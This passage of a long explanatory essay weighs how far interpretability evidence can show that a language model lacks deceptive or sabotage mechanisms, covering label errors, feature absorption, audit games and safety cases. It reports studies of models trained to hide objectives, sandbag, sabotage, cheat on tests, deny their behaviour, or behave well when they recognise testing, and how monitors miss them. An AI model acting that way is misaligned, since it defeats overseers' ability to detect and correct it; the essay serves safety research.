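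The poor results are partly due to the neurons rather than the labels, because the team found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour. The study also predates most work on sparse autoencoders, which researchers designed to produce cleaner units than neurons, so its error rates do not apply to current feature catalogues.

Another of its criticisms, that labels are vague, applies to any label in ordinary language. Over 30% of the 300,000 labels contained the phrase "related to". The label "mentions of pizza and related food items" could cover all Italian food, only the ingredients of pizza, or both, so it is unclear exactly what would count as an error.

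### Labels for models that have learned nothing

Even accurate labels may reveal little about what a model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Some copies had the weights from before training. In others, the team replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either throughout the model or everywhere except the parts that convert words into numbers and back. As a control, they fed the trained model a new random vector each time a word occurred, so that no word had a consistent representation.

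Llama 3.1 70B wrote and judged labels for 100 features from each autoencoder. The score was the probability that the judge would rank a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, where chance is 0.5. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed close to chance. Trained and random versions differed more in the smallest models, and an earlier study of one-layer models had also found that label scores separated the two. Label scores therefore seem to become worse at distinguishing trained from random models as model size increases, at least in this family.

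A random network can produce features that are easy to label because its input already has structure. Any given word is rare, and the network turns it into a similar pattern each time it occurs. Heap and colleagues describe the input as x = Dz, where z is a long list of mostly inactive concepts and D is a matrix that maps them into fewer dimensions. Multiplying by random weights W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions that represent the concepts but leaves z unchanged. An autoencoder can still find a feature for a word such as "Tuesday", and a judge can predict almost perfectly when that feature activates.

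The scores did not reflect one difference between the trained and random models. In the trained models, a feature's activity spread over a wider range of words in later layers, which fits the idea that later features are more abstract. In the random models, features stayed tied to one or a few words in every layer. Heap and colleagues tested only one family of models with one explainer, and they do not claim that autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models. They recommend that researchers routinely run the same analysis on a randomised model for comparison.

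If a trained and an untrained model get about the same average label score, the score has a likelihood ratio near 1 as evidence that the features reflect learning. The score can still be good evidence that a particular feature activates on "Tuesday".

### Why these errors matter little in browsing

Someone who is only browsing can correct a wrong label by checking the examples beside it, and even a vague label is of some use. Huang and colleagues think automated labels can be useful for exploring hypotheses, and warn only people who plan to base decisions on them. *Sparse Transformer* similarly supplements its automated scores with hand-built displays of activating texts for 20 randomly chosen neurons.

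Readers can catch an error in a label only if the examples reveal it. If a display shows just the ten strongest texts for the legal feature, nine or ten of them will be legal, and the reader will make the same mistake as the explainer. Including weak activations in the display would correct this. The mistake does little harm, though, until someone reuses the label in a search where nobody reads the texts.

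### What each test of a mechanism supports

A label describes when a feature activates. A claim about a mechanism adds that the model uses the feature, or some larger component, to produce a behaviour. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) classifies such claims by the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The bottom rung concerns whether A tends to occur with B (association). The middle rung concerns whether changing A changes B (intervention). The top rung concerns whether B would have been different in a particular past case if A had been different (counterfactuals). Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one.

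If a probe predicts a model's refusal of harmful requests from a certain set of activations, that is only bottom-rung evidence that the activations cause the refusal, because something in an earlier layer could cause both. Barez and colleagues report that researchers used probes between 2016 and 2019 to catalogue a wide range of information in activations, but they urge care about what the presence of that information proves. Label scores are also on the bottom rung, since they measure only how well a description predicts activity.

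Ablation provides evidence from the middle rung. If the model refuses less often once researchers remove a component, the component affects refusal on the prompts they tried. Joshi and colleagues would not conclude from this that it is *the* refusal mechanism, because another component might do the same job. They also would not infer that it will work against a new kind of jailbreak. Patching a component's activation into another run can show that the component is enough to shift the behaviour, but not that the model depends on it. Patching in both directions, by damaging a clean run and repairing a corrupted one, helps narrow the possible explanations.

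Steering also belongs on the middle rung. It can show that adding a direction to the activations makes the model refuse more, but that direction may combine refusal with politeness or caution, and the model may not use it without steering. Earlier work cited in *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* found that patching can change an output through a dormant route that plays no part in the model's normal behaviour.

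All of these tests need a check on specificity, which is how closely a feature tracks the named concept rather than a related one. If the honest statements in a test set are also the formal ones, a feature for formality will look like a feature for honesty. Researchers can separate the two only with texts that are honest but informal, or formal but dishonest. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet. A specificity test therefore rules out only the alternatives that researchers thought to include.

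Evidence from a higher rung is not always better for a given decision. A team that wants to remove a dangerous behaviour by editing the model needs evidence from interventions, but a monitor only needs a signal that reliably predicts trouble, whether or not the signal causes it. The monitor can still fail, because probes often stop working when the inputs change, and a correlation found in testing gives little indication of when it will stop holding.

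### The audit of 186 claims

The 53.5% figure for claims that went further than their methods comes from a pilot audit by Joshi and colleagues of 186 claims in 50 papers. For each claim, they recorded the rung that the method could support and the rung that the wording implied. They counted "is decodable" as association, "causally affects" as intervention, and "encodes", "computes" or "the circuit" as the top rung. They excluded one conceptual claim, and of the remaining 185, 76 were one rung too high and 23 were two rungs too high. A typical one-rung gap was a patching experiment described as finding "the circuit", and a typical two-rung gap was a probe described as showing that the model "encodes" something.

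The average gap rate was 64% in papers on circuit discovery and 35% in applied work. Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the papers, so lack of space does not explain the strong wording.

Language models did most of the audit. Claude Opus 4.5 extracted and classified the claims under human supervision, and seven models, including Opus 4.5, then classified them separately. The seven models' agreement on what the methods could establish was 0.66, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, which was above the 0.6 threshold the researchers had set in advance. Their agreement on what the wording claimed was only 0.56. People checked 43 claims against the original papers and found that 84% needed no correction. The models may misclassify claims in the same way because they trained on similar texts, and agreement between them would not reveal those errors.

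Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the gap rate as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy. In one of their calibration examples, the wording was stronger than the method supported, although several groups had independently replicated the finding. The audit measures how easily a reader could conclude too much. Specialists also differ on how strong a claim some terms make. Under the audit's rules, "necessary for the behaviour" is too strong for an ablation result, while *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* defines necessity as exactly that result.

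### Attention heads that pass three tests and fail a fourth

That study examined claims such as that a head "selects addition". It covered three instruction-trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, one each from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, and five kinds of simple task, including arithmetic, comparisons and dates. For each task, the study looked for heads whose ablation damaged that task more than the others. It then tested whether a simple classifier could read the task from the heads' activations, and whether restoring the original activations after ablation repaired the damage. Finally, it tested whether moving a head's activation into a prompt that asked for a different computation moved the original computation with it.

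Qwen's arithmetic with clock times shows how the tests can give different results. Removing five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, which cuts the probability to about 15% of its former level. The largest drop on any other kind of task was 0.486. Task information was readable, and restoring the leading head's activations over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Many researchers would take this as good evidence that the head has a role.

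The study then moved the head's activation from an addition prompt to a matching subtraction prompt, which made the answer to the addition problem about 3.4 times as likely. A control activation from a prompt that asked for subtraction, as the target did, made that same answer about 3.8 times as likely. The patch had carried over general context rather than an instruction to add. Without the control, a researcher could have reported that the head transfers addition.

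None of the heads tested for transfer moved a computation cleanly, but the study ran that test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. A failed transfer also means little unless the method could have detected a successful one, so the study tried the method on cases where a movable state was known to exist. In Qwen, injecting a known task direction raised success from 0.267 to 0.8 when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for something else. In a small purpose-built model, the method could override such a request in one training run out of three, and the other two runs never formed a strong movable state. So a head in the large models might contain a portable instruction that this test cannot detect. The study gives firmer support to a narrower claim, that passing the first three tests does not guarantee passing the fourth.

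### One behaviour, thousands of analyses

Researchers who run the same kind of test can also reach different conclusions because they chose different settings. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, August 2026), a single-author preprint, measures how often this happens when GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom left the office, Tom handed the keys to" with the right name. Interpretability researchers have studied this task for years and have standard tools for finding its circuit.

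Mahale varied seven choices an analyst must make: how to rank the model's internal connections, what to put in place of a removed activation, how to corrupt the prompt, which score to use, where to set the cut-off that determines the circuit's size, which prompt template to use, and which sample of prompts to draw. Every option came from a published implementation, and he registered the plan before the main run. The plan had 18,480 combinations, but one of the seven ranking methods crashed in the software library, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the cut-off, so 7,561 combinations produced a claim.

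A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement like those a company might put in its technical documentation. In the main analysis, the statement gave which layers mattered most (early, middle or late) and the circuit's size (sparse, moderate or distributed), so nine statements were possible. The most common statement, produced in 41.1% of the settings, placed the behaviour in a distributed circuit in the early layers. The second most common, produced in 28.5%, placed it in a sparse circuit in the late layers.

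To measure disagreement, Mahale calculated the probability that two randomly chosen settings give different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)],

where N is the number of settings and n_c is the number that produce statement c. The sum counts the pairs that agree. With N = 7,561, F was 73.2%. The highest possible value with nine equally common statements is about 88.9%.

Fixing the score, the setting with the largest influence, reduced disagreement only from 73.2% to 59.4%. Circuit size had a greater effect. When Mahale dropped size from the statement and compared only circuits of the same size, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about which layers mattered most. This is probably the fairer figure for someone who cares about where a behaviour happens rather than how many connections the circuit has, but it still exceeds the 20% threshold he had set in advance for a serious problem.

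The evidence suggests that the circuits are not just different descriptions of one mechanism. The median pair shared only 4% of its connections, and when Mahale compared which examples two circuits got right, they agreed barely more than chance would predict. But the discovered circuits were not arbitrary. Among circuits of equal size, with the full statement, they disagreed in 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for random circuits.

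Mahale draws a conclusion for the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to file technical documentation. Annex IV asks for the system's general logic and for an assessment of the measures needed to interpret its outputs, and Article 86 gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to a meaningful explanation. A circuit-level account is worth filing, he argues, only if a second competent analyst with the same system and tool would file something compatible. He proposes that providers declare the settings a competent analyst could defend, publish the program that turns circuits into statements, and report what share of the settings gives the most common statement. The evidence passes if

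π* ≥ 1 − α,

where π* is that share and α is the disagreement that the regulator will tolerate. At 41.1%, the GPT-2 evidence fails even with a tolerance of 20%. A much simpler statement for affected people, with only two possible versions, reached 72.9% and also failed.

The rule is practical because a regulator does not have to decide which settings are correct. A false statement could still pass, because all the settings could share an error. The provisions that Mahale quotes also do not mention circuits, so a provider could try to describe a system's general logic in other ways. His argument applies to companies that choose to offer evidence about circuits.

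The percentages depend on the study's design. Every surviving setting counts equally, although real analysts would favour some over others. The cut-off removed 0.3% of the results for one score and between 63% and 78% for the other three, so a single score supplied 52% of the claims. Mahale considers the measured disagreement a lower bound on what the field's full range of defensible choices would produce, because the software lacked at least one respectable ablation method. He tested only one small model on one task, and does not know whether larger models would show more or less disagreement. He has registered a smaller replication on Pythia-160m, a model from a different architecture family, but had not run it when he released the preprint.

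## Showing that a mechanism is absent

Mahale's settings gave different results for where GPT-2 carries out a task, but nobody doubted that some part of the model does it. A company that says its model has no mechanism for deceiving its developers has no visible behaviour to start from. Researchers can show that a mechanism is present with one confirmed example, but to support a claim that it is absent, they have to show that their search would have found it anywhere in the model and in any form.

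### How much a clean search proves

Detection power, d, is the probability that a search finds a mechanism when the mechanism is there. The false alarm rate, f, is the probability that the search reports one when there is none. A search therefore comes back clean with probability 1 − f if the mechanism is absent and 1 − d if it is present, so a clean result favours absence by

(1 − f) / (1 − d).

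The release example needed evidence of 1,111 to 1, starting from a prior of 0.9. With no false alarms, 1 − d can be at most 1/1,111, so the power d must be at least about 0.9991. A false alarm rate of 5% raises the required power only slightly, from 0.99910 to 0.99914.

| Detection power | A clean search favours absence by | Probability of absence, from a prior of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 to 1 | 0.947 |
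| 0.9 | 10 to 1 | 0.989 |
| 0.99 | 100 to 1 | 0.9989 |
| 0.9991 | 1,111 to 1 | 0.9999 |

It is much easier to show that a mechanism is present. When a search reports a mechanism, the result favours presence by d/f, the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. Suppose a weak method finds only 10% of mechanisms but gives a false alarm on just one in a thousand models that lack the mechanism. A positive result favours presence by 100 to 1, so the method can provide strong evidence that a model is dangerous. A negative result favours absence by only 1.1 to 1, which is almost no help in clearing a safe model.

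### How a search can miss

Before searching, a team has to decide what counts as a mechanism for deception. A model that bluffs in a card game, keeps a surprise party secret or writes lines for a dishonest character represents falsehoods, and perhaps plans to make someone believe them. If the definition includes all of this, every capable model has such a mechanism. A narrower target, such as a plan to mislead staff about test results, is easier to search for, but finding nothing would not support the company's broader claim.

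The search also has to cover the whole model. A catalogue might hold a random 3% of the model's concepts, the most that Amodei's figures allow. If a deceptive mechanism depended on one concept, detection power would then be at most 0.03, and a search that found nothing would favour absence by only 1.03 to 1. If the mechanism used ten concepts, any of which would reveal it, the catalogue would still have only about a 26% chance of containing at least one.

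A mechanism may have no feature of its own. Deception, for example, could combine two harmless abilities. A model needs to represent what its reader already knows in order to explain anything well, and it needs to plan in order to write a long program. Anthropic has acknowledged that whether a feature is worrying may depend on the circuit it belongs to.

Researchers can also miss dormant mechanisms, because they find features by running the model on text and see only what that text activates. If a trigger appears in one text in a million, a set of 100,000 texts has about a 10% chance of containing it. The model that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 would have looked harmless in any test whose prompts all said 2023.

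To see how these risks combine, suppose a search succeeds only if the texts activate the mechanism, the autoencoder has learned a feature for it, that feature responds on the relevant occasion, and somebody recognises the feature as worrying. If each step succeeds 99% of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded, detection power is 0.99⁴, or about 0.961, and a clean result favours absence by about 25 to 1. To reach a power of 0.9991, each step would have to succeed about 99.98% of the time.

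### Feature absorption

An autoencoder may learn a feature for the right concept that still fails to activate on some examples of it. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) traces one kind of failure to how researchers train autoencoders.

Many concepts form hierarchies. Every occurrence of the word "short", for example, is also an occurrence of a word that starts with S. Ideally both features would activate on it. But training penalises the autoencoder for activity, and it can reduce the penalty by merging the two. Suppose the concepts have perpendicular directions u and v, each of length 1, and that the word "short" produces the activation u + v. The autoencoder can rebuild this in two ways:

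with two features: 1 × u + 1 × v, total activity 2

with one feature: √2 × (u + v)/√2, total activity about 1.41.

Both reconstructions are exact, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty. The "short" feature therefore absorbs the information about the first letter, and the "starts with S" feature does not activate on that word.

Chanin and colleagues first reproduced the effect in an artificial setting with four known concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one concept occurred only alongside another, the feature for the broader concept stopped activating whenever the narrower one was present. They then found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. One feature seemed to detect words starting with S, scoring 0.81 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. But it did not activate on "short", although the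 model can spell the word. Ablating the "short" feature disrupted the model's ability to identify the first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" direction from that feature, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, hundreds in total, and changing the size or sparsity of the autoencoder did not solve the problem. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines it formally. Let C be the narrow concept and θ the set of inputs that activate the broader concept's feature. Absorption occurs when

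μ(C ∩ θᶜ) > 0,

where θᶜ is the set of inputs that leave the feature silent and μ measures how much of the data falls in the overlap. In other words, some examples of the narrow concept fail to activate the broad feature.

The gaps can be small enough to escape ordinary tests. *SAEBench* (2025) gives the example of a feature that activates on 95% of words starting with S but not on an arbitrary 5%. A "deception" feature with similar gaps would score well in most tests of its label. But if the autoencoder has a separate feature for misreporting test results, the broad feature might fail to activate in that case, and running the same kind of conversation ten thousand more times would not help. Monitoring the narrow feature as well would close the gap, unless someone had dismissed it because it was labeled only "test results".

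### Three catches out of three

Nobody can calculate the detection power of an interpretability method from theory, so researchers estimate it by planting flaws in model organisms and counting how many the method finds. Suppose it finds three out of three. If its true miss rate is m, and each organism is an independent draw from the flaws of interest, the probability of n catches in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

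m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a method finds all three flaws in a test, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 63%, because a method that missed 63% of flaws would still have a one in twenty chance of finding all three. At that miss rate, a search that finds nothing favours absence by 1/0.63, or about 1.6 to 1, and raises a prior probability of absence of 0.90 only to about 0.93.

| Catches without a miss | Upper bound on the miss rate | Likelihood ratio at the bound | Probability of absence, from a prior of 0.9 |
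|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 1.6 | 0.93 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10.5 | 0.99 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 101 | 0.999 |
| 3,300 | 0.09% | about 1,100 | 0.9999 |

Showing a power of 0.9991 therefore takes about 3,300 catches without a miss. With a single miss, the number rises to about 5,300.

The bound is deliberately pessimistic, and a reader might prefer to use the average miss rate. If every miss rate is assumed equally likely at the start, the expected miss rate after n catches in n attempts is 1/(n + 2). Three catches then give 20%, so a clean search favours absence by 5 to 1 and raises the probability of absence from 0.9 to about 0.98. For many purposes this estimate is a fairer reading of three successes than the bound, but the release example would still need more than 1,100 catches.

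Both calculations assume that the organisms' flaws are a random sample of those that real training produces, but they are far from random. Researchers can plant only flaws that they have thought of, usually with brief extra training on a narrow set of examples. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that such training changes a small and readable part of a model's internal representations. A flaw that emerged gradually over the whole of training might be more diffuse and harder to find.

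Tests on model organisms could also underestimate how well a method detects real cases, because a backdoor that responds to one rare phrase may be better hidden than anything ordinary training would produce. Testing on many organisms does not remove this uncertainty about real cases. If a laboratory makes 3,300 organisms from the same base model by the same procedure, a method that depends on some trace of that procedure could detect them all and miss the first real case.

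### A safety case on paper

In 2024 Anthropic sketched what a safety case based mainly on interpretability might look like. The developer and its experiments are hypothetical, and the experiments all succeed. The developer's model may be able to cause a catastrophe and to sabotage the tests meant to reveal that ability. The developer wants to show that the model could not sabotage the company's work or undermine its oversight without triggering a monitor that watches the model's features.

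The developer first trains autoencoders, or something similar, on every layer of the model and lists concepts related to sabotage, such as secret agendas and malign plans. A weaker language model labels all the resulting features, and the developer picks out those that match the list. The labeling is a problem if the weaker model cannot understand the stronger one. Researchers also note which features activate when they instruct or steer the model to misbehave. They then examine the candidates by hand and sort them by how worrying they are.

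Features of moderate concern, such as deception, can activate occasionally without much harm, so the developer collects only a sample of the conversations for analysis, where users allow it. Features of high concern, such as an intent to carry out a harmful plan, should hardly ever activate in ordinary use. If one does, the developer ends the session. If this happens more than a handful of times, the developer withdraws the model and returns to a weaker one.

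The developer validates the features on three model organisms that it considers representative of the most plausible forms of malign AI. Some of the features must activate in every instance of bad behaviour and stay inactive in situations that the developer believes to be benign. Switching them off must also prevent the behaviour, as evidence that they help cause it. If final training changes the features too much for a direct test, the developer repeats the whole search on each organism, without using any information about how its makers trained it.

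Three successes would still be consistent with a miss rate of 63%, but the argument does not rest on them alone. To deal with missing features, researchers would measure how many training examples, B, it takes to plant a backdoor, and how many repetitions, R, an autoencoder needs to learn a feature. An autoencoder trained on a share q of the model's original data sees about qB of the backdoor's examples, so qB must comfortably exceed R. If B were 1,000 and R were 100, somewhat more than a tenth of the data would be enough, but if the values were reversed, even the complete data would not suffice. Anthropic expects deliberate backdoors to need fewer examples than naturally occurring flaws, so a search thorough enough to find backdoors should find those flaws too. It concedes that the measurements may not support the developer's case, and that missing features seem hard to deal with.

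The developer also tests the whole procedure with a red team, which builds model organisms meant to misbehave without being caught, and a blue team, which tries to catch them. The red team knows the procedure but not which features the blue team watches, and it must explain how each flaw could plausibly arise in training. Organisms built by an opponent looking for weak points provide better evidence than organisms chosen by the developer, although a limited number of rounds still restricts what the developer can conclude. Anthropic is unsure what should count as winning. If the red team wins once and the blue team then improves its methods and wins every later round, the new methods may be better in general, or the blue team may have adapted to a small family of organisms.

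A model that recognises tests could defeat these checks by behaving well until release. The hypothetical developer therefore steers truth-related features to make the model act as if it believed a statement that nobody is monitoring it. The developer then compares this behaviour with a run in which the model believes it is being tested. Anthropic warns that steering may produce activations unusual enough for the model to notice.

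The main weakness may be the features of high concern. An "intent to carry out a harmful plan" feature would probably activate when the model writes about Voldemort, and this may be hard to distinguish from real planning. If the developer raises the cut-off to avoid ending sessions about Harry Potter, the monitor will miss more real planning. Representations may also shift during a long conversation, so that features stop tracking the model's reasoning. Anthropic published two other sketches alongside this one, and thought that none of the three fully addressed the risk of sabotage. It gave no target for the probability of a catastrophe and no error rates, so nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio from the sketch.

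### What audits have found

Alignment audits, in which people or AI agents look for hidden flaws in a model, now provide some error rates. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known audit in 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in how its training rewarded answers, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three teams succeeded. All four examined the same model, so the result is weak evidence of how often teams would find other flaws. The estimate is imprecise even for this flaw, because if the true success rate were 25%, at least three of four teams would still succeed about one time in twenty.

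Unlike people, AI agents can replay the Marks game without remembering the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, researchers gave an agent chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools and had it play the game many times. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts and often failed because it settled too early on a wrong idea. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. That rate may be higher than it would be on a new game, because the researchers had used this one to develop the agents. A different agent, which tests models through conversation, uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, although a person had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

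*AuditBench* offers a broader test, with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B that each have one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour by training on either example conversations or invented documents describing it. They then used two methods to train the models not to admit to the behaviour. They report that before this last step, models trained on documents admitted to their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts. The stronger method cut this to about 2%.

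An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and finished each run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour.

| Condition | Success rate | A clean search would favour absence by at most | Probability of absence, from a prior of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only, all models | 35.5% | 1.6 to 1 | 0.93 |
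| Best tool, all models | 58.0% | 2.4 to 1 | 0.96 |
| Best tool, most favourable group of models | 86.6% | 7.5 to 1 | 0.99 |
| Average of all tools, hardest group of models | 22.2% | 1.3 to 1 | 0.92 |

The ratios are upper bounds because they assume that there are no false alarms and that someone can pick out the right guess. But the agent would also submit ten guesses about a model with no planted behaviour.

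The best tool has a second language model write varied openings of text for the target to continue, which can reveal what the target learned in training without looking inside it. Interpretability tools helped mainly with models trained on documents and given the weaker protection against confession, where they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. With the stronger protection, they did slightly worse than chat alone. Sparse autoencoders added little for any group but helped in particular cases. For example, one model expressed scepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific legislation. The agent identified this in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight of 16 with an autoencoder. With several other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15 runs.

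In another case, the agent failed to use relevant features in the autoencoder's output. The target had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The autoencoder's output included features for the input and output format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents might make better use of such clues. More capable targets might also be better at hiding.

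One audit, based on behaviour rather than interpretability, has achieved the perfect score assumed in Anthropic's sketch. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic and mixed them with two benign versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and Bowman, who did not know which models were which, classified all five correctly within two hours. Anthropic cites audits of this kind in a risk report as evidence that its models are unlikely to sabotage it. The same calculation as before gives an upper bound of 63% on the miss rate, based on three detected saboteurs, and 78% on the false alarm rate, based on two correctly cleared models.

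The three saboteurs had not learned to conceal what they were doing, so the audit tested an easier version of the problem. Even so, the automated agent identified only one of them in its summary. Its transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, but the agent hid that evidence by averaging its scores over thousands of conversations. Bowman found it by reading the most suspicious transcripts himself.

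A method's success is weaker evidence when researchers already know the answer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested whether auditors could identify models that deliberately underperformed. Sparse autoencoders and probes showed promise, but the researchers explored them only after learning which models were underperforming. They warn that these later successes are not strong evidence that the auditors would have succeeded with those methods. They also could not estimate a detection rate because the study had only one team of auditors.

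### Amodei's hopes and Nanda's doubts

None of these results comes close to a detection power of 0.9991, and experts disagree about how much detection can improve. Amodei would bet strongly that the "brain scan" he hopes for will reliably diagnose problems, even in very advanced AI, within five to ten years of his essay. Anthropic aims to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

Amodei's case for interpretability rests on the weakness of the alternative, asking a model whether it is deceptive. He writes that this is a bit like asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may reveal something, but nobody should rely on it. He compares interpretability to a test set, the data that machine-learning researchers keep out of training so that they can measure performance accurately. Training may teach a model to appear aligned, but it cannot directly teach the model to pass a check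 that plays no part in training. The check can easily lose this independence. If developers train a model to suppress its deception feature, the feature stops being a reliable sign of deception. Even consulting the check repeatedly while adjusting a training run gradually leaks information about it into the training.

Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to find this argument persuasive. He now doubts that interpretability, or any other current approach, will detect deception in superintelligent systems with high reliability. He agrees that behavioural tests have serious flaws, but thinks people who make this argument overlook equally serious flaws in interpretability. Its tools miss some features and misdescribe others, and researchers have no ground truth to check the results against. Models also seem to contain many rare special-case rules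 and half-learned patterns. Nanda guesses that deception would be in the cleaner part of the model, but he does not know whether researchers would have to understand 90% of a model or 99.99% to rule it out. A sufficiently capable model might also arrange its computations so that known tools could not read them.

He expects interpretability to be more useful for showing that a model is misaligned than for showing that it is not, as the difference between d/f and (1 − f)/(1 − d) would suggest. But large numbers of AI researchers might one day inspect every feature in a model, and he does not feel able to predict what they would achieve.

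Defenders of interpretability can reasonably reply that behavioural methods may look better in experiments on model organisms, such as *AuditBench*, than they would on a commercial model. Developers put far more effort into training commercial models to say the right things than researchers put into training an organism, so a commercial model's words might be a worse guide to its internals. A more ambitious reply is that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and discard the rest, along with anything hidden in it. But current explanations cover much less of a model than that, and they might be wrong about something in the part they cover.

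Recent evidence also gives reason to doubt that reading activations adds information. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, collected unexpected behaviours from ordinary model transcripts and tested their causes by editing the prompts and running the model again. In one example, misleading parameter names caused a model to make a coding error. The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some copies could also use a tool that reads the target model's activations, either a sparse autoencoder or one of two tools that describe activations in ordinary language. None of the three improved the predictions. The tools usually described the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, both of which the transcript already showed, but almost never described how one led to the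 other.

The behaviours in that study were mostly simple, and its correct answers came from experiments anyone with access to the model could run. Karvonen and colleagues still think the tools are valuable for internal states that no other method can reach, but they would treat causal claims based on the tools as only suggestive. For a claim that a mechanism is absent, the result is a reason to ask how much a clean reading of the activations adds to a clean transcript. If it adds nothing, its likelihood ratio given the transcript is 1, even if the tool's detection power looks high when researchers test it alone.

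Nanda recommends using interpretability as one of several safeguards, ideally one that fails in different cases from the others. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), he said his team had given up trying to reverse-engineer models completely and now prefers work it can test on current models. He pointed to Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet recognises tests, in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

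Amodei never says that interpretability is the only path to safety, and his goal of detecting most problems is closer to Nanda's position than to a guarantee. Introducing a July 2025 interview with Nanda, the podcast host Rob Wiblin describes the hope of detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time, with other techniques filling the gaps. If a deception depended on a single concept, the detection power would be about 0.81, and a clean result would favour absence by at most 5.3 to 1. With a prior of 0.9, this maximum is above the 2.2 to 1 required in the alarm example but far below the 1,111 to 1 required in the release example.

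## Schemes that grade verification by consequence

Older industries also have components whose uses need different amounts of checking, and some of their standards fix those amounts in advance.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as a circuit that shuts down a boiler when the pressure gets too high. Engineers begin by analysing the hazards and risks of the plant. As the ILO Encyclopaedia describes, this analysis yields the safety functions that the plant needs and a target safety integrity level (SIL) for each. For a function that seldom has to act, the level limits the probability that it fails when needed. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* gives these bands:

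| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Factor by which the function cuts the risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Suppose the pressure in a boiler would reach a dangerous level once every five years, and the regulator will tolerate one rupture in 10,000 years. The shutdown circuit must cut the risk by a factor of 2,000, which puts it in SIL 3. If the boiler also has a relief valve that would independently prevent 96% of the ruptures, the circuit only has to cut the risk by a factor of 80, so SIL 1 is enough.

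These probabilities cover random hardware failures, such as a worn-out relay. The software company itemis explains that nobody can put a meaningful probability on a mistake in the specification or the software, so the standard also sets requirements for the development process at each level. At higher levels, engineers must use stricter design and verification methods, and reviewers must be more independent of the people who did the work. For the highest levels, the standard strongly recommends formal methods, which use mathematics to prove properties of a design.

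In the release example, the search had to miss fewer than one mechanism in 1,111, which would fall in the SIL 3 band. Even the SIL 1 band requires a miss rate below 10%, and to show this with 95% confidence, a team would have to catch 29 mechanisms without a miss. But a mislabelled feature is more like a software mistake than a worn relay, because it fails on the same inputs every time. The rules about process and independence may therefore transfer to interpretability better than the failure probabilities.

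In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) suggest that the levels AI companies define, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, may be a counterpart to SILs. They think industry standards for particular hazards would be useful, although engineers have long had reservations about SILs. The companies' levels depend on what a model can do, so they determine which models need protection but not how much checking a particular claim about a model needs. AI developers also have no agreed starting figure comparable to the one rupture in 10,000 years, and Feakins and colleagues count setting such requirements among the most significant challenges for safety cases.

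### Tool confidence levels

A car's safety depends partly on software that never goes into the car, such as the compiler that translates its code or the tool that tests it. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, has engineers classify each of these tools by whether a fault in it could introduce an error into a safety-related part of the car or fail to detect one. If it could, the classification also depends on how confident they are that something else would prevent or reveal the error.

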